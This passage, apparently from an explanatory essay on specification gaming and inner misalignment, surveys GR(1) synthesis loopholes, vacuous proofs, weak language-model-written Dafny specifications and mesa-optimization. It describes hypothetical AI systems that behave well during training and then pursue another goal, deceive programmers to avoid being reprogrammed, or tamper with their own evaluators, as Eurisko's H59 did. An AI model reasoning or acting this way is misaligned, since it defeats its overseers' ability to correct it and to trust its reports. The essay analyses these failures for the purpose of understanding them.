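A widely used class of specifications called GR(1) has a stricter reading that prevents this. It doesn't let a controller break a guarantee with a definite deadline before the environment has broken one of its own step-by-step rules. In the example, the light misses its deadline at step 2, before anyone has pressed out of turn, so the controller violates the specification. But if the engineer relaxes G to "the light eventually turns green after every press", the controller has not definitely failed at any step, and the permanent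 red light again satisfies even the stricter reading.

#### Remedies from 2014

Bloem and colleagues list four things people want from a controller. It should fulfil G whenever A holds, which is all the standard formula requires. It should also do as well as it can when A fails, keep trying when success depends on luck, and help the environment to fulfil A where possible.

One example is an air traffic system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption is false, and a controller can serve none of them and still satisfy the formula. An engineer would prefer it to delay a few planes. One remedy is to rank outcomes by how badly the guarantee fails, so that a small breach of the assumption leads to a small loss of service.

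For the fourth, they consider methods that treat the environment as a second player with its own goal. Assume-guarantee synthesis, for example, designs two components together so that each works with any version of the other that meets the other's specification. Under the cooperative payoffs in the table, a crossing that stays red forever is the worst outcome instead of a win.

Bloem and colleagues compare 11 approaches, including the standard formula, and none meets all four aims. Assume-guarantee synthesis does not help with the second or third aim, and for some specifications it has no solution even though a working pair of components exists.

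#### A robot that blocks another robot

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, use an existing synthesis tool, slugs, to demonstrate the problem. Two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column.

The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right. Both need the middle passage, and a sensible solution is for the controlled robot to wait until the other has crossed and reached its corner before crossing.

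Slugs produced a different strategy. Once the other robot has moved to the upper row, the controlled robot drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can never visit that corner again, which makes the assumption false and so satisfies the specification. If the other robot is slow to set off, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead. In both cases, the controlled robot also stops visiting its own corners.

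Majumdar and colleagues require a strategy to be non-conflicting: at every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to fulfil the assumption made about it. A robot that parks permanently in the other robot's corner violates this requirement.

An engineer could not add the requirement to the formula, because a formula of the usual kind classifies each run separately by what happened in it, and this requirement concerns what else could still have happened. The researchers therefore changed the search algorithm. In their maze tests, the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy whenever blocking was possible. When the other robot could jump over the controlled one, and so could not be blocked, the standard algorithm found strategies that performed the intended task. The comparison is good evidence that the form of the specification caused the blocking.

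The better strategies are larger and usually take longer to find. In a maze with 20 rows, the blocking strategy had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the non-conflicting one had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. A synthesis tool that selects for small controllers would therefore tend to produce the blocking one.

The remedy also assumes that the other robot is as flexible as its description allows. If that robot must return to the lower left corner to recharge before it goes to the upper right, a non-conflicting strategy might still block it, because the model does not include the battery. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) instead counts something as an environment assumption only if the agent cannot make it false. This definition rules out the trick, but the engineer then cannot use the assumption about the other robot in the maze, because the controlled robot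 can make that assumption false.

### When a specification passes vacuously

An engineer can also write a guarantee that is vacuously true, meaning that it holds because the situation it describes never arises. "Every request is granted" is true of a system that prevents any request from being made, just as "all my yachts are insured" is true of someone with no yachts.

Vacuity checks detect this by making the statement harder to satisfy and testing it again. To check "every request is granted", a verification tool can replace "is granted" with something impossible, such as "is both granted and not granted". A system that ever receives a request can't satisfy the new statement. If the system still passes, it never receives a request, so the original pass was vacuous.

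| System | "Every request is granted" | "Every request is followed by something impossible" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants all requests | Passes | Fails | Genuine pass |
| Ignores one request | Fails | Fails | Genuine failure |
| Blocks all requests | Passes | Passes | Vacuous pass |

The same check detects the crossing whose light never turns green. Replacing G with something impossible gives "if A, then the impossible happens", which can hold only if A is never true. The red-light controller passes this test, which shows that it meets the original specification only because A is never true.

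Vacuity checks take little computation, but they detect only complete blocking. A system that accepts and grants one request and then blocks all others would still get the verdict "genuine pass". The non-conflicting requirement is stronger in this respect, because the environment must still be able to fulfil its assumption at every point, whereas a vacuity check needs only one run in which the environment fulfils it.

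### Where verified systems still had bugs

In controller synthesis, a search produces the controller from a specification. Formal verification more often starts with a program that people have written. They also write a specification, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. A distributed system consists of several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when machines crash or the network loses messages, which programmers find hard to get right.

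| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could cause a tool to accept incorrect programs |
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

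The absence of known protocol errors is a strong result for verification. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for such errors, and mature systems without proofs have many. They caution that they studied only three systems, all research prototypes, and may have missed some bugs.

The 16 bugs were in places where the proofs relied on unproved assumptions. Verdi's proof, for instance, assumed that the connecting code would deliver complete requests. The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these parts that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

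These were ordinary mistakes and not objective gaming, because no search had selected them for scoring well. But IronFleet's specification had a gap that could have led to gaming: it didn't require the server to discard duplicate requests, although IronFleet's code did so. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the researchers removed this safeguard with a small patch, and the program still verified. The altered system could charge a customer twice if it received the same payment request twice. A search for the fastest server that met the specification might well have made the same change, since checking for duplicates takes time.

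### Weak specifications in machine-generated code

Language models can now write programs together with specifications and proofs. They are trained systems, so their mistakes are not evidence about hand-built ones. But the specifications they write are readable formulas, and researchers can measure how much each one leaves unspecified.

Much of this work uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method can have preconditions, which its inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which its outputs must satisfy. The verifier tries to prove that every permitted input produces an output that satisfies the postconditions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that passing the verifier is not enough, because the specification may be too weak to capture what the programmer intended.

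#### Finding a different program that passes

Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some permitted input, and strong if it allows exactly one for every permitted input. Their tool, DafnyCert, makes small changes to a program, keeps the versions that still pass verification, and runs them alongside the original to check for different outputs. It works much like GenProg, but it uses a proof instead of a test suite and searches for loopholes deliberately.

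One example is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. DafnyCert replaced the entire method with one that returns 0, and the replacement passed verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462. The benchmark containing this specification had labelled it strong.

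DafnyCert automatically found a differing program for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications in the study, or 91.9 per cent. The study covered two benchmarks:

- In Dafny-Synthesis, where people had assigned the labels, 51 of 218 specifications were weak. People had labelled 19 of these strong.
- In VeriEquivBench, 70.2 per cent of the supposedly strong specifications in files with one method were weak. The overall rate of weak specifications there was about 89 per cent, but this says little about normal practice, because the benchmark's makers had asked a language model for one weak specification per problem.

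A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. If the task is to return any even number from a list, a good specification should allow every even number in the list. The ladder example is a clear failure because that task has only one right answer. A strong specification can also be wrong, because it can require the same wrong answer every time.

DafnyCert also checks for vacuity. It adds a statement that is always false to the end of the proof and runs the verifier again. If the verifier proves the false statement, the assumptions contradict one another, as they would if a precondition required a number to be both above 10 and below 5. No input could satisfy that precondition, so any program would meet the specification. Silva and colleagues note that failing to prove the false statement does not guarantee that the assumptions are consistent, because the verifier can't find every proof.

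#### Verified code with nothing to prove about its output

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method for generating verified code, using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had proved that they would finish and avoid certain illegal operations, but nothing general about whether their answers were right. On two other benchmarks, the share without a postcondition was about 90 per cent.

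Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted HumanEval programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification file. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference or empty despite having one, so this figure does not measure how many programs had meaningful postconditions. They trace the missing postconditions to the original method's prompt, whose example had none, and also blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate.

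They found a related problem in their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions lack such a reference. In two sets of Rust programming tasks, 11.48 and 14.82 per cent of the programs that passed both this check and the verifier still failed hidden tests. Weak or mistaken specifications are a likely cause, though faults in the tests or in the translation to Rust could also cause these failures.

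Other researchers have found similar gaps. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, that fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures by models trained to write Dafny specifications, and classes 60 as weak, 51 as impossible to verify and 4 as trivial. If trivial specifications are the clearest sign of cheating, the models did little of it. Most of the weak specifications described only part of the task.

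### What a proof guarantees

A proof establishes that the program's output satisfies the postconditions for every input the preconditions allow, provided that the verifier, compiler, operating system and hardware work as the proof assumes. A test suite establishes much less, because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to include.

Whoever writes the specification still has to decide which inputs to allow, what to require of the output and what to assume about the program's environment. For the bank transfer program, they might start with the postcondition that a customer's balance never falls below zero. A program without the overdraft check would now fail, whatever the size of the transfer, but a program that refused all transfers would pass.

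The author could add a condition that a transfer must go through whenever the amount is no larger than the balance. This excludes both the program that refuses every transfer and the original bug. A program could still take the money from the sender without paying it to anyone, since neither condition mentions the recipient. A third condition, that the recipient's balance must rise by the same amount, would exclude that program. The verifier can check each condition for every possible amount, but it cannot detect that the author has forgotten to include one about the recipient.

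## Which failures need a learned objective

Dantzig's diet, GenProg's patches and the crossing that never turned green all went wrong without a learned objective. Hand-engineering therefore does not prevent misspecification, but it might still prevent inner misalignment, in which a system comes to pursue an objective other than the one people trained or selected it on. The argument that it does so has two premises:

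1. Inner misalignment requires an objective that a selection process produced. Training is one such process, and a search over programs is another.
2. People write the objective of a hand-engineered system, so no selection process produces it.

If both premises are true, a hand-engineered system cannot be inner misaligned. The first is true almost by definition. The second is true of only some hand-engineered systems.

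### An objective that nobody wrote

Hubinger and colleagues describe inner misalignment with two nested searches. Training chooses a system's settings, θ, and the system then chooses its own behaviour, π:

θ\* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

E is the expected value, O_base is the objective used in training, and O_mesa is the objective the system itself uses. The outer search scores settings only by the behaviour they lead to, so settings with different inner objectives get the same score if they lead to the same behaviour during training.

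In their example, an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It scores equally well in training whether it has learned to seek doors or red things. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

A route planner runs only the inner search, and its author wrote the objective. But two kinds of fault in hand-written systems can look like inner misalignment.

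Suppose the planner's author adds a heuristic that discards any street narrower than four metres before the planner scores it. The vans then keep to wide roads even where a narrow street would be quicker, and an observer might conclude that the planner's goal is to use wide roads. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve its "behavioral objective", and remark that arguably even a brick has one. The planner's behavioural objective differs from its written one because the heuristic is faulty, but the program contains no second objective for comparing routes.

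The other fault does involve a second objective. Suppose a dispatch program orders the day's deliveries to minimise total time, and calls a separate parking routine that minimises the driver's walk. On a busy street, the routine sends the van round the block for six minutes to save one minute of walking. Both parts search for the best score on an explicit objective, and the two objectives conflict. By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, the parking routine is still not a mesa-optimizer, because a programmer wrote it and the dispatch program did not find it by searching.

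Neither example refutes the first premise, although the parking routine shows that even without learning, an optimizer can contain another optimizer with a conflicting goal. Learning allows the inner optimizer to have a goal that nobody wrote.

### Testing the second premise

Fixed-rule systems trivially satisfy the second premise because they do not search for a high score on any objective. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a trained system that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however well it is trained.

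A search system with a fixed objective can produce a learned objective only if its candidates can have objectives of their own. A chess move or a menu cannot, so the only objective in a chess program or in Dantzig's linear program is the one its author wrote. GenProg's candidates are whole programs, which can contain a search. It is still very unlikely to build a new planner inside an image library, because it can only delete statements or copy existing ones, not because its score is written by hand.

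The second premise is weakest for systems that change their own rules. Lenat wrote the procedure Eurisko used to rate its heuristics, but Eurisko generated many of the heuristics itself, and one of them could in principle have contained its own objective.

### What disappears when people type the objective

Where both premises hold, four kinds of failure disappear or change their form.

#### Goal misgeneralization

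The agent in the red-door mazes could learn the wrong goal because its training was consistent with more than one goal. If a programmer writes a planner for the same mazes and specifies the goal as "reach a door", the planner doesn't have to generalise a goal from examples, so it still heads for doors when they are blue.

The planner could still go to the wrong place if the programmer had defined a door as a red rectangle in the camera image. That would be misspecification, because the planner would pursue exactly the objective in its code. The practical outcome is the same as in the trained case, so writing the objective by hand helps only when the programmer can define the goal correctly.

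#### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond its next modification. It must be able to model that a process is selecting it for some other objective, and what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to go away eventually.

They illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it has learned the objective of reaching corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs.

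| Agent's choice | Runs that end at B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B in the first run | 1 | Training then changes its goal to A |
| Go to A twice, then to B | 3 | Training finds nothing to correct |

An agent that knows all this will go to A until training is over.

A route planner has no training process to deceive. But programmers also modify the systems they write by hand, and a sufficiently capable planner could deceive them to avoid being modified. Suppose someone gives a slightly wrong objective to a planner whose model of the world includes its programmers. If they correct the objective, the planner will score worse on the original one. The plan with the best score might then be to behave well until the programmers can no longer intervene.

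Byrnes describes an AI system that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop. It rejects the thought of letting her reprogram it, because that would make a cure less likely, and favours the thought of tricking her. This reasoning depends on a goal about the future and an ability to account for people when planning, and it works equally well if a person typed in the goal rather than the system learning it.

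None of the hand-engineered systems described so far could do this. Dantzig's program had data on foods but no representation of Dantzig, so it could not plan around his corrections. These systems could not deceive people because their models were narrow, and a hand-engineered system with a broad model of the world would not have that protection.

#### An objective that nobody can locate

Hubinger and colleagues point out that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which its behaviour may not reveal. In 2019 they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given neural network was a mesa-optimizer, because researchers had limited ability to interpret networks and no precise general definition of an optimizer. In a fixed-objective search system, programmers write the objective into the code and know where it is.

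People can know where the objective is and still fail to predict what a search will do with it. Dantzig knew his whole objective and did not expect his diet program to recommend vinegar.

#### Gaming that spreads into other misconduct

Rewarding a trained system for one kind of cheating could make it misbehave in unrelated ways. The same weights in a neural network contribute to many behaviours, so an adjustment that strengthens one behaviour can also change others.

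Byrnes's discussion of ambiguous rewards suggests how this might happen. Penalizing lying and penalizing getting caught lying can produce exactly the same history of rewards, but they teach different lessons. Likewise, the reward a system earns by fooling a test does not determine whether it learns a trick that works only on that test or a general tendency to fool whoever is testing it.

A hand-written planner that sends a van through the park has no general tendency of this kind. The gravel path on its map does not affect the code that records fuel use or prints invoices.

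H59, the Eurisko heuristic that put its own name on other rules' discoveries, is a harder case because Eurisko could change its own rules. Lenat does not report that the trick changed anything else the program did, but his account is only a paragraph long, so the omission is weak evidence. Eurisko's structure is a better reason to think the trick did not change the program's other behavior. Each heuristic was a separate unit, and a rise in H59's Worth did not alter the code of the others.

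The program could, however, spread a successful trick. Its rule for generalising operations with a good record also applied to heuristics, and H59 would have looked like an excellent candidate. A broader version of H59 might have added its name to new units as well as new conjectures.

Lenat writes that it was difficult to prevent "this generic type of finessing", which could mean that he saw other examples, but H59 is the only one he describes. If the finessing had spread within Eurisko, it would have done so by explicit copying, and each copy would have been a new unit with a name and a list of its creators. In a neural network, a similar change could affect many behaviours at once without leaving such a record.

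### How a search over programs can bring the problem back

Suppose a delivery company writes a program that generates small route planners, each with its own scoring formula. The program tests them on a year of deliveries in the company's home town and keeps the one whose vans arrive soonest. One candidate minimises driving time, and another minimises the number of traffic lights. In the home town, the quickest route always happens to have the fewest lights, so both candidates choose the same routes. The program keeps the second because its formula is shorter.

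The company then opens a branch in another town. The direct street there has three sets of lights and takes 6 minutes, while the ring road has none and takes 14. The planner sends every van round the ring road.

This is inner misalignment in the full sense. The company selected for early arrival, which was what it wanted, but the planner it selected searches for something else. The system has no neural network, and anyone can read every line of its code. The second premise fails because the planner's objective came from the search, not from the people who wrote the test for choosing a planner.

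Someone could argue that the company's program, like Eurisko, was learning. The claim would then cover only systems in which no search chooses an objective, and the fact that people wrote a system's code doesn't show that it is one of them.

#### When selection favours a candidate that searches

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why a search over programs might select a program that is itself an optimizer. The first is that a short program can produce complicated behaviour by using a general search procedure. The list of correct turns through a large maze might have hundreds of entries, while a general method for solving mazes fits in a few lines. A search biased toward short programs could therefore select the general method even if it has tested candidates on only one maze.

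The second reason concerns variety. Hubinger and colleagues measure the power of a search in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. In their toy model, an outer search has P bits to spend on N different situations, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend f(x) bits on building a program that does x bits of searching for itself in every situation, and divide the rest equally among the situations. The total for each situation is:

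(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that each bit of inner search costs 50 bits to build, so f(x) = 50x.

| Number of situations, N | No inner search (x = 0) | Everything spent on inner search (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits per situation | 20 bits per situation |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |

In a model by Hubinger and colleagues, it is better to prepare a solution for each situation when there are few, but to build a program that works out its own solutions when there are more than 50. They acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, including the assumption that the situations have nothing in common.

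#### Could Eurisko have produced one?

Eurisko worked in eight fields, and by this reasoning the variety should have favoured heuristics that could do their own searching. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss whether a search can find an optimizer. A search that makes small changes will find one only if the intermediate versions also do well, and an optimizer may be useless until much of it is in place.

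Lenat's experience suggests that this was a serious obstacle. He compares a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, where a random change is likely to cause an error. Eurisko improved programs only where he had already split the code into slots. It seems very unlikely that a chain of such changes would earn a good rating at every step and end in a new planner.

The closest thing to an inner objective in Lenat's account is the goal of finding a ship that could destroy a lifeboat, which one of Eurisko's own rules set. The goal was a step towards winning, even though the resulting ship would have lost to any normally armed opponent, and Eurisko still judged fleets by the results of their battles. If Eurisko had kept adding such ships in 1982, when the new rules had made lifeboats nearly useless, that would have been a small case of goal misgeneralization, but Lenat doesn't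 report that it did.

Lenat also hoped that Eurisko would invent new games. It would make up rules, simulate the game and rate it by criteria such as whether it had a surprise ending. A game's rules normally define winning, so a program that invented a game and then looked for good strategies would be optimizing for an objective that no person had written, although Lenat's criteria would still have determined which games were kept.

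### Optimization daemons

The idea that a search can produce a searcher with different aims is older than the word "mesa-optimizer". The Alignment Forum's reference page *Mesa-Optimization* cites a similar idea in a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. It also gives 2016 as the probable date of *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment.

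Arbital uses the term "daemon" for an optimizer that forms inside a system under heavy optimization pressure. Its main example is natural selection, which favoured organisms that left more copies of their genes and in one case produced brains that could plan. At first, those brains' goals correlated fairly reliably with reproduction, but the correlation weakened once people began to share ideas and gained abilities very quickly. Hubinger and colleagues use the same example and mention the decision not to have children. They warn that the comparison with evolution would not hold under close scrutiny, and prefer their own term because "daemon" suggests something too human.

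Arbital lists several conditions, any one of which would be enough to prevent daemons. Two of them apply to hand-engineered systems:

- The optimisation pressure is too weak to create one.
- The candidates are so limited that none of them could be an optimizer, however hard the system searches.

The second condition explains why Eurisko's fleet designs could not have produced a daemon. The number of possible ships was enormous, but each design was a list of guns, armour and engines. A list like that does not compute anything, so it could not run a search.

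Eurisko's heuristics did not meet this condition, because they were written in Lisp, a general programming language that can express any kind of planner. Their safety in this respect depended on the first condition. Eurisko spent more than 10,000 hours on microchip design alone, but it ran on the computers of the early 1980s, and most of its changes were small. The same protection would not extend to a modern program that searched over code with vastly more computing power, even if people had written every line of that program.

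### Programs with aims of their own

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this line of thought to an extreme case, a prediction method called Solomonoff induction that a person can define in a few sentences. It starts with every possible program, discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far, and weights the rest by length. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 210-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the weight of a 200-bit one. The prediction is a weighted average of what the remaining programs output next.

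This scheme requires no training, and its objective is to predict the data. Christiano argued that some of the programs with the most weight might still contain beings with their own aims.

Xu sets out the main steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Very few bits can specify a lawful universe. For example, Conway's Game of Life has only a few simple rules for switching squares on a grid on and off, but they can produce very rich patterns. In some of these universes, something like evolution would produce beings with preferences. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make decisions, and arrange for their universe to output the right data. Once their program had gained enough weight, they could change a prediction to influence a decision.

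*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why a description of another universe that simulates ours might be shorter than a direct description of our own. A program that predicts a camera's output needs both the laws of physics and an address for the camera, since the data might have come from anywhere in the universe, including the inside of a star. Simulators would be interested only in places where somebody makes important decisions, so the address would be shorter.

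Invented figures show how this could matter. If the laws of physics take 300 bits and the camera's address takes 200, the direct program is 500 bits long. If the simulators' universe takes 350 bits and the address of the right simulation takes 140, the second program is 490 bits long and has 1,024 times the weight. If that address took 160 bits instead, the second program would be 510 bits long and the direct program would have 1,024 times the weight. Wyeth does not know which program would be shorter.

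One substantial objection, raised in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The beings inside the programs therefore couldn't use it or simulate anyone who did, at least not in the literal sense many versions of the argument seem to require.

Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care very much about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that they will interfere loses weight the longer they don't. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the method is probably not malign in practice. He isn't sure whether the question matters in practice for AI.

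A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes limiting the length and running time of the programs, which gives a version that a computer could in principle run. Its total prediction error is guaranteed not to exceed that of any efficient program within the limits by more than that program's shortest length in bits.

Another commenter replies that this does not exclude a program with aims, which could predict accurately for any length of time and then make one false prediction. The arithmetic supports the reply. A prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits of error, so a guarantee that total error will not exceed 1,000 bits allows up to 100 such predictions, at any point.

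No hand-engineered system has run a search on anything like this scale. The argument matters mainly as a limiting case for the question of whether written objectives prevent inner misalignment. It describes a search and a selection rule that people could write down completely, where any misaligned objective would come from the candidates.

### Was H59 inner misaligned?

On a strict definition, H59 would be a case of inner misalignment only if it were an optimizer, meaning that it searched through possible actions for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. H59 did not search and applied the same trick every time.

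A rule would have counted as an optimiser if, for example, it had listed ten possible changes to Eurisko's records, predicted its own Worth after each and made the change with the highest prediction. H59 is closer to the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example, which keeps water in the bottle without optimising anything.

A looser definition of inner misalignment would require only that the search selected H59 for something other than what Lenat wanted. H59 meets this definition, since Eurisko kept it for its recorded credits and Lenat wanted useful heuristics. But the same definition would cover GenProg's deletions and even Dantzig's bouillon cubes, so it would no longer separate inner misalignment from misspecification.

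H59's failure clearly came from the gap between the Worth that Eurisko computed and real usefulness. Eurisko selected heuristics by computed Worth, and H59 scored 999 out of 1,000, so it met the criterion for selection almost perfectly. Lenat had created the gap when he designed the ratings and left the records open to change.

H59 is therefore best classed as evaluator tampering made possible by a misspecified score. Eurisko's search produced the rule but did not give it an objective, so H59 is not an example of a hand-built system whose inner objective conflicts with its selection criterion. The planner that avoids traffic lights would be an example, but it is hypothetical.

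### Written objectives that rely on learned concepts

Many practical systems combine a written objective with trained parts. A delivery robot might search for the quickest route, with a large penalty for passing within two metres of a pedestrian, and use a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. A person wrote the objective and anyone can read it, but the network learned from examples what counts as a pedestrian.

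A search can make the network's errors matter much more than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose the robot compares 200 routes that all pass close to pedestrians, and the network has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly marking each one as clear. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly clears at least one route is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A wrongly cleared route avoids the penalty, so the robot will choose one over the other routes if the penalty is large enough.

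In this failure, the network generalised wrongly from its examples, as trained systems do, and the hand-written search then selected for the mistake. Reading the objective's code would not reveal the problem, because the word "pedestrian" looks correct.

Hubinger and colleagues see some advantage in this division of labour. If a network only has to predict an objective that people have specified, training corrects its bad predictions even when they happen to lead to good behaviour. In a system that learns everything together, training rewards the good behaviour and may leave the bad prediction in place. The advantage is limited to situations like those in training. For example, a network that has seen only adults might still fail to recognise a child.

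Byrnes expects one type of future AI system, modelled on the brain, to have a reward function that people write and a value function that the system learns. Even a perfectly accurate value function would be a problem, because it would predict an enormous reward from tampering with the reward function, and the system would find that plan attractive. A value function that failed to predict this would be inaccurate, which Byrnes defines as inner misalignment. He concludes that some problems are easier to understand without dividing them into inner and outer.

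He also points out that learned concepts can change after people have started to rely on a system. Suppose the system's goal is to do what a particular person wants, and at first it models her as having a single consistent set of wishes. If it later learns that her wishes conflict and depend on her circumstances, it is no longer clear what the goal refers to, even though the written goal has not changed. A planner that gets its concepts from a hand-written table can have the wrong concept from the start, but it will not revise that concept after people have started to rely on it.

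### Failures by kind of system

The table covers systems without trained parts. Its entries for fixed-objective search systems apply when the candidates are moves, plans or designs. If the candidates are programs that could contain a search, the entries for rule-changing systems apply instead.

| Failure | Fixed-rule system | Fixed-objective search system | Rule-changing system |
|---|---|---|---|
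| Misspecification | A rule can be wrong, but no search exploits it | Yes, as in Dantzig's diet | Yes, as in Eurisko's faster but faulty code |
| Evaluator tampering | No search to favour it | Only if a candidate can change the records or code behind the score | Yes, as with H59 |
| Deceiving or obstructing programmers to protect a written goal | No | Possible in principle if the system can model and plan around people | Possible in principle on the same condition |
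| Goal misgeneralization | No | No | Possible if a selected rule has its own objective, but Lenat reports no case |
| Deceptive alignment | No | No | Possible in principle, but far beyond Eurisko's abilities |
| An objective that nobody can locate | No objective to locate | No | Possible if the search produces code too complicated to follow |
| Gaming that spreads into other misconduct | No | No | Possible through copying and generalising rules, but Lenat reports no case |

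## What readable rules and code do for finding and fixing gaming

The author of a route planner can open its code, find the line that scores routes and change it. Nobody can edit the weights of a neural network so directly. This is a good reason to expect people to catch and correct gaming more easily in hand-engineered systems. But people call a system transparent for at least three different reasons:

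- They can read each rule or line of code and understand it.
- They can predict what all the rules will do together.
- They can find the objective and edit it.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Dantzig knew his diet program's objective exactly but could not predict its menus. A classic expert system may contain hundreds of rules that any specialist can read, but no statement of their common purpose.

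Readable rules can produce unpredictable behaviour because they affect one another. Suppose a program for loading vans has three rules. Fragile parcels go on the top shelf. Fragile parcels over 20 kilograms go on the floor, so that nobody has to lift them. Any parcel on the floor can have others stacked on it. Someone who checked the rules one at a time would approve all three, but together they let the program stack boxes on a heavy glass lamp. A careful reader would probably notice the problem with only three rules, but with several thousand, they would first have to know which rules to compare.

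### XCON's readable rules

Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers with so many options that most of the systems it shipped were unique. McDermott's 1981 paper *The Formative Years* describes how he built an expert system at Carnegie-Mellon University to check the orders. The program, first called R1 and later XCON, added missing parts and worked out where the 90 or so components of a typical system should go.

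One of its rules applies when the program is placing modules in a cabinet, has picked a certain type of terminal interface and has found that enough slots are free. The rule then makes the program check for panel space. An engineer could read this rule and judge whether it was right.

Knowing when a rule would take effect was harder. At every step, the program compared all its rules with the current state of the order and applied one that matched. If two matched and one covered a narrower case, it chose the narrower one. Adding a rule could therefore stop an old, unedited rule from applying. McDermott estimates that a typical order took 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. If the choices were independent, there would be about 10^477 routes through the program.

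The rule base grew quickly. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a Digital employee, put it at 2,500 rules in 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gave a figure of 6,200.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,000 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 281,000 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | 125,000 |
| December 1980 | 850 | 361,000 |
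| 1984 | 2,500 | 3.1 million |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million |

Most pairs never interacted, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. But anyone changing a rule had to know which other rules it could affect, and the number of possible pairs grew much faster than the number of rules.

Soloway and colleagues report that about half the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 12 changes every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

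Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem a "nightmare" and trace much of it to rules whose roles nobody had properly specified. A rule contains its conditions and actions, but not the reasons for them. For example, one condition might identify the right component, while another only delays the rule until a different rule has run. A maintainer who deleted the second condition as redundant would change the order in which the rules run. Yen and colleagues proposed a system meant, among other things, to make rules more predictable by making their precedence explicit.

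These are reports that XCON was hard to change. They do not measure how often its maintainers wrongly predicted the effect of a change.

#### Faults that appeared only in use

Digital tested the program in late 1979 by having six experts examine its output for 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on each of the last 48. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and concluded that the program was ready for regular use.

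From May to December 1980, the assembly plants reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the parts database, errors in the input, and complaints about configurations that were correct. The first two classes made up about two fifths of the reports, so roughly 16 per cent of orders may have exposed a fault in the rules.

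The program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders during the test. McDermott writes that experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when they saw the program make a mistake. Readable rules made the faults easy to repair but did not reveal them in advance.

In July 1980 a plant manager complained that the program was adding missing parts to the roughly one-fifth of orders that were incomplete. This surprised McDermott, since completing orders was one of the main reasons for building it. But the plants assembled whatever they could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so they needed a plan without the added parts. The program worked as intended, but its developers had misunderstood what the plants needed.

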